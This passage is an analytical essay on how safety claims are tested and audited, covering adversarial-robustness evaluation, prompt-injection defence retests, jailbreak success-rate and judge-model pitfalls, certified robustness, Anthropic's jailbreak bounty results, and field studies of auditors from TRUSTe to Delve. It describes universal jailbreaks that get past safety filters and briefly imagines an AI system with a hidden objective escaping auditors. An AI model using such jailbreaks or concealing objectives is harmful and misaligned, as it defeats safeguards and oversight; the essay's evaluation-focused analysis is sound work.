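But an attack can also fail because the person running it made a mistake, which makes the defence look good. Sanity checks are meant to catch such mistakes. An attack should succeed more often when it is allowed to change a picture more, and it should always succeed when there is no limit. If the success rate levels off at 60% however much change is allowed, the attack is faulty. Carlini and colleagues also suggest planting a flaw, by building a deliberately broken model and confirming that the attack defeats it.

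Released code lets other people find mistakes the inventor missed. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detection methods from 2017 before they could test them, because they couldn't get the code even by asking for it. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding defences as testing them. By 2020, the code for all thirteen defences was public or available on request.

For the most capable language models, the trend may have gone the other way. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) point out that outsiders can usually rerun an ordinary image-classification result, but can hardly ever rerun a test behind a statement such as "this model gives no meaningful help with weapons". They accept that developers often have a good reason to withhold the test questions, which may themselves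 be dangerous, and propose that developers who disclose less evidence should make weaker claims. A developer who publishes everything could make the full claim. One who shows the material only to confidential reviewers could make a qualified claim, and one who shows it to nobody could mention the result as background but couldn't use it to argue that a model is safe to release. This seems right to me in principle as a rule for readers, whether or not a conference adopts it.

 

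A checklist can also become a badge. Carlini and colleagues warn that their own is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that a completely ineffective defence could probably satisfy every item on it. Athalye and colleagues had earlier described five warning signs that a defence is only hiding its adversarial examples, and had added that the signs might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers then began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound, although a defence can show none of them and still be unsound.

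### Retests in 2026

More recent results are less uniform. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tests a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The defence restricts what the agent may do instead of relying on the model to recognise bad instructions. Ordinary attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and adaptive ones 2.6%, so the defence seems to have held.

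The result is preliminary (n = 3, no peer review), and the direction of the change is odd. An attacker who knows the defence can always fall back on the ordinary attack, so an adaptive attack should do at least as well. When it does worse, the difference may be noise, or the adaptive attack may be weak. Carlini and colleagues propose a sanity check for this case, and on these numbers the test fails it.

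A defence can also fail a new test without its inventors having been wrong. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) retested several published defences against an adversary who knows about them, and describes the results as those of a harder test, not as a correction of the original papers. This is fair if the original papers claimed only to stop the attacks of their day, though a buyer who read "robust" in the title may have expected protection against more than those attacks.

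Stronger attacks don't expose every faulty evaluation. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines what a defence reads while it is being scored. Suppose the chatbot firm's filter sees the tester's original request during the audit, but would see only a disguised version in real use. The filter will look better than it is, however skilled the tester. In the experiments, the researchers kept the defence, attack, prompts and scoring the same and changed only the text they put into one internal slot. Depending on that text, the defence showed a statistically significant benefit in three of four settings or in none.

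*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, finds that some vulnerability to adaptive attacks recurs across types of defence. It also finds that the evidence doesn't support ranking the defences, because researchers tested them with different levels of access and effort.

### What counts as a success

Most of these studies report an attack success rate, but two such rates may measure different things. Suppose two teams test the same chatbot with the same 100 forbidden requests, each with a 1% chance of working on any one try. The first team tries every request once and reports a success rate of about 1%. The second team tries every request 100 times, counts a request as successful if it ever works, and reports about 63%. Both rates are correct, but a reader who compares them could wrongly conclude that the second team has a far better attack or tested a far worse chatbot.

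*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes an unequal comparison in a published paper, which reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a well-known rival. The 89% was based on the best of 392 answers per request, while the rival was given only one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

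Repeating a request many times can work about as well as a clever attack. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from another study and put each one 50 times to Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, set to give highly varied answers. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of the 17 attack methods in the original study had scored 88%, although the scoring wasn't identical. For the shop, the success rate over many tries matters more, because an attacker can keep asking.

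The requests may be harmless, in which case a model gets a worse safety score for answering them helpfully. The same study's list of forbidden requests included one asking how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the list's ten requests about political activities.

Somebody also has to decide whether each attack worked, and researchers usually leave this to another language model, the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that are equally safe, so that half of all attacks succeed on each. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, but it makes different mistakes:

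| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks that the judge recognises | 76% | 90% |
| Failed attacks that it counts as successes | 16% | 30% |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks clearly worse, and testing more attacks wouldn't correct this because the error is in the judge. Real judges may be less accurate than this one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used human readers to check leading judges and found that, on average, the judges did no better than a coin flip on the unusual answers that attacks tend to produce. Some attacks that seemed more effective may only have been better at fooling the judge.

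A buyer comparing two products needs to know how many tries each request got, who chose the requests, and how often the judge was wrong about each product. These details also matter for claims about rates, such as the chatbot firm's "at most 1 in 100". They don't matter much if the claim is that an attack never works, because one confirmed success disproves it.

### A certificate with a proof

The two defences that Athalye and colleagues left out in 2018 had proofs, and a proof can rule out attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The best-known defence with a proof is randomised smoothing. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) make many copies of a picture and add random noise to every pixel of each copy. They then run an ordinary image classifier on all the copies and take the most common label as the answer.

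Let σ be the strength of the noise, and let p be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label. Then no change to the picture smaller than R can alter the answer, where

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, then R is about 1.16.

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. A change of size 1 could turn one pixel from black to white, or shift each of 1,000 pixels by 8 of the 255 brightness levels.

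The formula is based on the worst case for the defender. The noisy copies form a cloud around the picture, and the classifier labels 99% of the cloud "cat". Altering the picture moves the centre of the cloud, and the attacker wins if at least half of the moved cloud gets labels other than "cat". In the worst case, all the other labels lie together behind a flat boundary, and the attacker moves straight towards it. Since 1% of the cloud is already across, the boundary is 2.33σ from the centre, and the attacker has to move the centre that far to put half the cloud across. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the formula can't be improved without knowing more about the classifier.

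The calculation needs p, which has to be estimated from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong, so if they certified 10,000 pictures, they should expect at most about ten false certificates. The arithmetic is the same as for the chatbot's clean conversations, but here the sample is representative because the defender makes the noise. The method is clever because it uses a random sample to support a conclusion about the worst possible attacker.

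The sample size also limits the certificate. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, p is only known to be above about 0.99993, and R can't exceed about 3.8σ. Stronger noise allows a larger R, but it makes the pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified a correct answer for 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1, 19% at 2, and 12% at 3. Certifying each picture took 110 seconds.

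A certificate is a claim that the answer won't change, not that it's right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*. They imagine a classifier that gives every picture the same label with a probability of 75%. It's useless, but it gets a certificate for every picture. Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem in their experiments by counting only correct answers, but a company that uses the classifier doesn't know the correct answers. If an attacker altered a picture before it arrived, the certificate may also apply to the attacker's label. Cullen and colleagues add that attackers who can see the certificates can use them to guide their attacks. They suggest that certificates may currently offer more "security theater" than security.

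That criticism is too harsh for the theorem, which states exactly what it guarantees, but it's a reasonable worry about the word "certified". A buyer could easily think "certified" covers rotated pictures, larger changes, or pictures that nobody has certified yet, and the guarantee covers none of these.

The guarantee is also hard to extend to the systems that most people now use. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no existing defence combines provable guarantees, practical robustness and scalability to models that handle both text and images. It also isn't clear what a useful certificate would cover for the shop's chatbot. Somebody who wants an address can type anything, so a proof about small changes to a harmless message would leave out most of the attacks that the shop worries about.

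### Prizes for breaking a safeguard

When nobody can prove that a system is safe, a developer can offer money to anyone who breaks it. This commits the developer to a claim before the test, provided that the rules define a break. Anthropic has tested its safeguards against weapons-related requests this way. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original safeguards, two filters trained on artificial examples that follow a written list of permitted and forbidden content. One filter checks the user's input, and the other checks the model's output.

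Constitutional classifiers are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic's researchers, defines what counts as failure. Testers get eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack succeeds on a question if the answer scores at least half as many points for detail as the answer of a model without safeguards. The paper classes an attack that succeeds on more than five questions as a high-risk vulnerability.

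The requirement for detail makes sense because getting past a filter can make a model less capable, and a jailbreak that produces only vague or wrong answers isn't much use. One attack on the older filters lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32%, and another lowered it to 49%.

By this standard, the older filters failed. Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, and four of the attacks worked on all eight questions. The successful testers reported that these four took 27 hours on average. In response, Anthropic replaced the design with a filter that reads the question and the answer together, which closes off the general weakness behind the attacks, much as Böhme recommends. A later version does the same in two stages to reduce computation.

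| Version | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One filter for question and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |

The rate fell by about half, but the numbers are small. If the first two versions were equally vulnerable and every query had the same chance of success, the second would still do this well about a quarter of the time. Measuring successes per query is also odd, because thousands of hopeless queries from testers make a safeguard look better, just as harmless questions about delivery times do. The versions also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the prizes for the third.

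The final version adds a check on the model's internal activity. Cunningham and colleagues report that in more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight questions "comparable in detail" to those of an unprotected model. This is a good result, but the condition differs from the one for high-risk vulnerabilities. An attack that got 60% of the detail on all eight questions would count as a high-risk vulnerability, but it's unclear whether it would count against this claim. Replacing "comparable" with a numerical threshold would make this clear.

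The usual objection to prizes is that one may go unclaimed because few skilled people tried to win it. Anthropic's results support this. No participant in its bounty programme found an attack that got the two-stage version to answer all eight questions in nearly full detail. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Someone who saw only the programme's results would have wrongly concluded that the version had no universal jailbreaks.

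An unclaimed prize is still some evidence that a safeguard is strong if someone would probably have claimed it had the safeguard been weak. Results from the older filters show that people working under similar rules can find universal jailbreaks when a system has them. If the final version were as weak as the first, people would probably have found at least one in 1,700 hours. It's hard to say how probable this is, because the average of 27 hours leaves out everyone who tried and found nothing.

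A developer could strengthen the evidence by reporting how many people took part, how long they spent, and what they had broken before. The size of the prize matters too, because someone who can sell a jailbreak for more has little reason to submit it. The developer could also plant a flaw in some participants' version to see whether they find it.

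## Field studies of seals, inspections and paid auditors

Experiments and prizes show whether people can find a flaw when they have strong reasons to look for it. Working auditors also have to keep their clients and compete on price, and often nobody checks their reports. To learn what audits achieve under those conditions, researchers need a field where they can check the auditor's findings independently. Most of the best evidence therefore comes from studies of junk mail, factory emissions and workplace injuries rather than AI.

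### A seal for trustworthy websites

In the early 2000s, websites could buy a privacy seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier of its kind, to reassure visitors. Microsoft and eBay displayed the seal. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether sites with a seal behaved better than sites without one. He studied about half a million of the most visited websites, using ratings from the company SiteAdvisor, whose software gave each sign-up form a new email address and counted the messages that arrived. The software also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware.

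| | Sites | Share rated untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal, a competitor | 287 | 1.0% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. One of them, Maxmoolah.com, offered "free" gifts, and an email address entered there received 485 messages a week. Edelman still found the difference when he accounted for the sites' popularity, and when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

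TRUSTe's seal appeared on 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so its likelihood ratio was about 0.45, which is worse than a badge's. A visitor who was 97.5% sure that a site was trustworthy should have dropped to 94.6% on seeing the seal.

Edelman's explanation is that the seal attracted sites that sent junk mail, rather than causing them to send it. This is adverse selection, a problem familiar from insurance, where the people who most expect to make a claim are the most eager to buy. A famous bookshop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, but a site that makes its money by selling email addresses may gain a lot. Such a site would have little reason to apply if the certifier examined applicants closely, but TRUSTe relied mostly on applicants' own accounts of what they did.

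TRUSTe also had little financial reason to be strict. Certified sites paid it up to $7,999 a year, and it earned nothing from a site it turned away. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Edelman cites a count of two certificates revoked in ten years.

Visitors would probably learn to ignore the seal eventually, and sites would then stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that visitors learn slowly, so a certifier whose first members are reputable can benefit from their reputation for years. His figures fit this. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 counted as untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 members in January 2006. But he judged each year's members by their later behaviour, which assumes that an untrustworthy site had always been untrustworthy.

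TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study, saying that 12% of applicants didn't earn certification and that every certified site had needed to change something first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's finding. A 12% failure rate doesn't show whether the right applicants failed. And a certifier that attracted the worst applicants could improve each of them a little and still have members that were worse than the average site. Edelman's comparison can't show how the same sites would have behaved without a seal.

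The study has other limits. TRUSTe's rules didn't forbid heavy emailing, so some of the 50 untrustworthy sites may have fully met its standard. Edelman answers that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. He is probably right, but that means the result is partly about a misleading logo. He also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

The competing seal, BBBOnLine, looks better, and Edelman credits its more detailed review of applicants. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Only 3 of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, so few that the difference from other sites could be chance, and among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, he estimates that those with the seal were more likely to be untrustworthy than those without it. BBBOnLine also charged applicants up to $7,000 a year, so charging applicants doesn't by itself explain TRUSTe's result. BBBOnLine's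 strictness seems to have been hard to sustain. It had a backlog of applications, issued only 631 certificates, and later closed the programme to new applicants.

TRUSTe's problems went beyond lenient standards. According to the FTC (2015), the US consumer-protection agency, TRUSTe promised to recertify its members every year but failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled the case in November 2014 and paid $200,000 (The Register, *Online privacy firm coughs $200k to settle 'deception' charges*, 2014). These lapses came too late to explain Edelman's result, since his list of members dates from January 2006.

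### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should pay the auditor comes from a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, Gujarat has required certain heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits the plant three times a year, measures pollutants in its water and air, and reports to the plant and the regulator.

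The plants chose and paid their auditors. The system had strong formal safeguards. The regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a plant that submitted no audit could lose its water and electricity. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and the researchers estimated that a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

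The researchers sent engineers to measure the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a few weeks, to check the auditors' readings. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, including 73% that were between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The engineers found 19% of plants in that band and 59% above the limit.

Readings just under a limit can have an innocent explanation. Plants might clean up exactly as much as the law requires, or the regulator might have set the limit at a level most plants already met. In either case, the engineers' readings would also have clustered just under the limit. Day-to-day changes in pollution could make an auditor's reading differ from the engineers', but an honest auditor's reading should then be higher about as often as it is lower.

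The researchers then changed the system for 233 of the 473 plants, chosen at random:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a fee from the plant.
- Engineers made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

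Near the end of the second year, engineers also re-measured pollution at plants under the old system so the researchers could compare the two systems. The percentages below are the researchers' estimates for all the water and air pollutants combined. The last row is approximate because it treats every compliant reading as correctly reported.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to the engineers | 44% | 39% |
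| Readings over the limit, according to the auditors | 16% | 33% |
| Violations that auditors reported as compliant | about 65% | about 14% |

The last row shows a false-pass rate measured in a real market. Under the old system, auditors were about 1.5 times as likely to report compliance when it was true as when it was false. Under the reform, this likelihood ratio was about 7.

Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, 15 of them in the second year. These firms reported more pollution at the plants they audited under the reformed system than at the others. They evidently knew how to measure pollution, but whether they reported it depended on the system, so better training would not have solved the problem.

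Plants under the reform also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. This is probably because plants responded to the penalties they actually faced rather than to the legal limit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where it found pollution above ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where pollution was under one and a half times the limit.

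The average reduction depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings are genuine, citing those plants' record of violations.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered, since each plant got all of them together. There is some evidence that pay for accuracy helped, because reported pollution in the reformed system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when that pay began, while reports under the old system did not. The researchers think the changes depended on each other. Auditors who got only higher fees could have kept the money and invented the readings as before, and if re-measurement had been the only change, a plant could still have picked an auditor known for leniency.

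Two years may also be too short to see how people would adapt. Duflo and colleagues raise the possibility that the engineers would eventually have begun to collude with the auditors. They put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at about $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

### Random inspections in California

Government inspectors avoid the conflict of interest that the Gujarat auditors had, but their effect is hard to measure. They often visit workplaces after an injury or a complaint. Those workplaces may look more dangerous than others, and may then improve simply because an unusually bad year is over. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that ordinary comparisons of inspected and uninspected workplaces can therefore be highly inaccurate.

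California's workplace-safety agency chooses some of its inspections at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 workplaces chosen this way with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no harm to employment, wages, sales or credit ratings.

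The injury count could also have fallen because employers became less willing to report injuries after an inspection. The fall in compensation costs makes this explanation less likely, at least if most of those costs come from serious injuries, which are harder to hide.

This is good evidence that inspections backed by penalties can change conduct. It doesn't show that a pass from a Californian inspector is a reliable sign of safety, because an inspector with poor judgement might still frighten an employer into repairing the machinery. The study is therefore useful to someone who wants audits to make companies more careful, but a buyer who wants to know which company is safe needs the inspector's false-pass rate, which the injury figures don't provide. The study also compares whole inspections with none, so it can't separate the effect of a fine from that of advice or embarrassment.

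### New York's audits of hiring software

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require independent bias audits of commercial algorithms. Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Employers that use it must have it audited every year for race and gender bias, publish the results, and tell applicants about the software.

The auditor compares how often the software favours different groups. If it recommends 50% of men and 30% of women for an interview, the impact ratio for women is 0.6. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so strictly speaking, no software can fail the audit. The results could still be useful, because applicants and journalists can judge the ratios for themselves, but only if employers publish the bad ratios along with the good ones.

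For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 of them and notices to applicants from 13. The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law by not posting a report, since some may not have used software that it covers, and an outsider can't easily find out which ones did. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing report may or may not indicate a violation.

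An employer whose software did badly can thus decide that the law doesn't apply to it and post nothing. *Auditing Work* (2024), which draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that the law hasn't created an effective auditing regime. The law doesn't clearly define which software it covers or what makes an auditor independent, so employers, software sellers and auditors largely settled these questions themselves. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every public report they knew of up to early November 2024 and found 44, covering 116 audits, for a city with a very large number of employers.

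The city agency that enforces the law was also a weak check on companies. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed its work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the agency's compliance reviews as inaccurate. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, the Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 potential violations where the agency had found one. The figures don't give a miss rate, because the violations were unconfirmed and one company may have had several, but they suggest that the agency missed most of the violations it could have found.

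The agency had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's press release, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted. Enforcement matters most in those cases. The agency has since agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

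None of these studies measured whether hiring in New York became fairer. They show that a law can require audits and still produce few of them, so the law is unlikely to have had a large effect.

Auditors had called for tighter rules before the law took effect. In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini surveyed 152 people who worked on or near algorithm audits and interviewed ten leading practitioners. They recommended mandatory independent audits against clearly defined standards, and mandatory disclosure of the main findings. New York's law requires independent audits, but its standard has no pass mark and employers can often avoid disclosure. A survey can only show what people in the field believe would help, and auditors stand to gain from laws that require audits.

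### Paying for audits nobody can judge

If a government responded to New York's problems by paying for better AI audits itself, it might not be able to tell a good auditor from a poor one. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) uses a game-theoretic model to show how this approach can fail even with generous funding.

In the model, an auditor chooses whether to invest in good testing tools. A poor auditor never catches an unsafe company, while a good one does so 60% of the time in the paper's main example. The tools cost the good auditor 1 unit of profit. AI companies see which kind of auditor they have and then decide whether to develop their systems safely. In the interesting case, companies take care if their auditor is good and cut corners if it is poor.

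The government can't tell which auditors are good. Suppose it has 1.2 units to spend per company and considers three ways to pay auditors. The table shows what each kind of auditor would earn.

| Payment scheme | Good auditor | Poor auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 for every audit | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 1.2 for each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
| 1.2 for every audit, repaid if an unsafe company gets through | 0.2 | 0 |

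With a flat fee, a poor auditor makes more profit than a good one because it gets the same payment without buying the tools. Rewarding auditors for catching unsafe companies also fails to sustain good auditing. Only good auditors can earn the reward, but companies behave safely when they have a good auditor, so it catches no one and never gets paid. The auditor would do better to stop investing, and companies would then go back to cutting corners. Raising the reward wouldn't help, because a good auditor would still have nobody to catch.

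Bova et al. recommend the third scheme, which they call vigilant incentives. A good auditor keeps its fee because the companies it audits are safe, but a poor auditor loses the fee once the government discovers what it missed. The fee only has to exceed the extra cost of being a good auditor, which is 1 in this example.

The researchers also simulated 50 auditors and 50 companies that gradually copied their most successful peers. When auditors were rewarded for catching unsafe companies, they ended up doing poor audits, and the companies ended up unsafe. When auditors instead had to repay their fees if they missed an unsafe company, many, but not all, became good auditors. Some grew complacent while companies were behaving well, which let unsafe behaviour return. Investing in better audits also didn't pay when companies cut corners regardless of the auditor, because even a good auditor missed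 some of them and lost its fee.

The model is an argument about incentives and uses no data from actual AI audits. It assumes that the government eventually learns which unsafe companies passed. That is reasonable for a chatbot whose leaks make the news, but less so for an AI system with a hidden objective, which might do nothing visibly wrong until long after the auditor has been paid. The model also assumes that poor auditors are merely incompetent. In Gujarat, many auditors who could measure pollution chose not to report it, and a company could likewise pay an AI auditor to overlook the problems it found.

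The Gujarat experiment suggests a way around the model's central difficulty. Engineers re-measured some of the pollution, so the regulator could pay auditors for accuracy. An auditor earned as much for correctly reporting a clean plant as for correctly reporting a dirty one, so good auditors didn't lose income by deterring pollution.

### Which features mattered

| | Who chose the auditor or inspector | Who checked the work | Result |
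|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | The website | Rarely anyone | Certified sites were worse than others |
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | Rarely anyone | Auditors passed most violations |
| Gujarat, reformed | Random assignment | Engineers, unannounced | Auditors reported most violations, and the dirtiest plants polluted less |
| California | The state | Not measured | 9% fewer injuries |
| New York | The employer | A city agency that missed many violations | Few published audits |

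In both cases where conduct improved, the company couldn't choose its examiner and could lose money over a bad result. Where companies chose their own examiner, the results were poor. This pattern is suggestive, but five cases from different fields can't establish which feature was responsible for the improvement. Only the Gujarat study compared two audit systems under otherwise equal conditions, and it changed several features at once.

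Independence from the client doesn't seem to be enough. New York's enforcement agency didn't depend on fees from employers, but it overlooked violations that the Comptroller's staff could find. In Gujarat's reformed audits, somebody regularly repeated part of the work, a check the New York agency lacked for its first two years. Penalties alone weren't enough either. Gujarat could always strike off dishonest auditors, but this had little effect while nobody re-measured the pollution.

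Some of this should carry over to AI. A regulator could choose one in five certified chatbots at random and have a second team repeat the search for leaked addresses, without telling the first auditor which chatbots were chosen. It could also look for results that cluster right at the passing limit. If a standard allows at most two successful attacks and a suspicious number of audits report exactly two, somebody should repeat those audits first.

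Re-measurement worked in Gujarat because a second engineer with the same equipment could get close to the true value. Two teams auditing an AI system may both miss a rare failure for the same reason, and their agreement would look like accuracy. A regulator that paid auditors for agreeing with the second team might discourage them from looking for unusual problems. Planted flaws would be a better check in such cases because the regulator knows the right answer in advance, but they only test for flaws the regulator has thought of.

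Random assignment would also be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year and hundreds of fairly similar plants. AI has only a handful of leading developers, and an auditor may need months to learn how one of them works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor has to learn a client's business first, which would fit AI better than a new auditor every year. In the model of Bova et al., the benefits of paying auditors shrink when the market has about ten AI companies instead of 50.

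The penalties may be the hardest part to reproduce. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, and the plants that reduced their pollution were those with the most reason to expect that penalty. More accurate AI audits might likewise have little effect on developers who expect to release the model whatever the auditor reports.

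## Certified systems that failed

The Gujarat experiment measured how often auditors missed a violation. Case reports can't measure this, because people mostly investigate a certificate after something has gone wrong. Three bad certificates are compatible with a false-pass rate of 50% or of one in a million. Case reports are also prone to hindsight bias. An engineer's worried email looks damning after a dam has collapsed, but the files of dams that are still standing may contain similar emails. Case reports are still useful because investigators can often work out from drafts, emails and minutes at which step an audit could no longer return a failing result.

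### Identical reports at Delve

Delve, founded in 2023, is a startup that sells software for getting through security audits. Many of its customers, which include well-known AI companies, want a SOC 2 report, which American businesses often demand before they buy software. The company being audited describes its security measures, and an independent accountant tests them and writes a conclusion. A Type II report covers how the measures worked over an observation period, which was three months for the Delve customers in this case.

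In December 2025, hundreds of Delve customers received an anonymous email warning that their draft audit reports were fraudulent and that anyone could open a Delve spreadsheet with links to them. An analysis of the leak followed on 18 March 2026, according to Sherry's *The Delve Scandal*. Its anonymous author, DeepDelver, claims in *Delve* (2026) to work for one of the customers and to have compared notes with others.

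The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports, and *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) repeats the allegation that 493 of them were nearly identical. DeepDelver found the same sentence about security software in 493 reports and the same ungrammatical sentence about security policies in 492, which doesn't by itself show that the reports were nearly identical. But DeepDelver also alleges that customers supplied only a signature, a short description of the company, a network diagram and an organisation chart, and that everything else came from a template. One customer had written its own detailed description, but its report still had the same tests and conclusions as the others.

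The more serious allegation is that the conclusions came before the evidence. DeepDelver found drafts for customers who hadn't yet described their systems, and these drafts already contained the auditor's tests, the results and the final verdict. Somebody had also typed nonsense into the spreadsheet, apparently to try out the software. One row gives "g" as the company's name, its system and its website, and the leak includes a draft for g with an auditor's report. If every draft had the same verdict, as DeepDelver alleges, then a made-up company received the same verdict as the real customers, which makes this an accidental version of the experiments with planted flaws.

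A high pass rate isn't suspicious by itself, because companies usually put off an audit until they expect to pass, and good software might get all of them to that point. Reports are more suspicious when they agree on details that should vary even among secure companies. According to all 259 Type II reports, the auditor couldn't test how the company responds to security incidents because there hadn't been any. DeepDelver concedes that this could be true. If each company had a 99% chance of getting through three months without an incident, all 259 would do so about 7% of the time.

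But according to the same 259 reports, no company had lost a customer or made a significant change to anyone's role. Suppose 90% of such companies keep every customer for three months, which seems generous. The chance that all 259 did so is then about one in 700 billion. Some were young startups with few customers to lose, but probably not all 259 were. The statements therefore probably came from the template and not from anyone examining the companies.

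Someone who reads only one of these reports can't notice this, because it's believable that one startup kept all its customers. But a report that would have been the same for any company is a badge, even if most of the companies that hold it are secure.

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies that the company conducts audits or issues reports. It says that independent licensed auditors test the controls and issue the reports, and that customers can choose their own auditor. Delve also says that overlapping language is expected because customers adopt a standard set of controls, and that its pre-filled board minutes are templates for customers to correct.

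Standard controls explain a lot of the shared wording, just as two restaurants inspected under the same hygiene code will get reports with the same headings. The controls don't explain why 259 companies would share the same findings about departing customers.

Delve's account also says that customers edit a draft report before the auditors test the controls. It therefore matters whether the drafts changed afterwards, though this sequence doesn't show that the auditors skipped the tests. DeepDelver compared the draft and final reports of one company, Ziina, found no difference except the auditor's digital signature, and says the same is true of the others. If this is false, Delve's customers could easily refute it by publishing final reports with test results that differ from the drafts.

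In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Kaushik writes that Delve grew quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve removed some audit firms from its network, offered customers free new audits, and halted automation that interacts with auditors' work. Kaushik still rejects the allegations and believes that an attacker bought the product under false pretences and stole the data. A theft would have no bearing on whether the drafts are genuine, and Kaushik himself calls the leaked file Delve's audit tracking spreadsheet. If Delve published how many customers passed a new audit by an auditor who was free to fail them, outsiders could judge how much the first audits had missed.

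Both sides accept that the spreadsheet and the drafts existed, but they dispute whether anyone did the testing. In May 2026, Chio described the allegations as unproven. He runs a company that helps businesses assess their suppliers, so he has some interest in SOC 2 being seen as unreliable.

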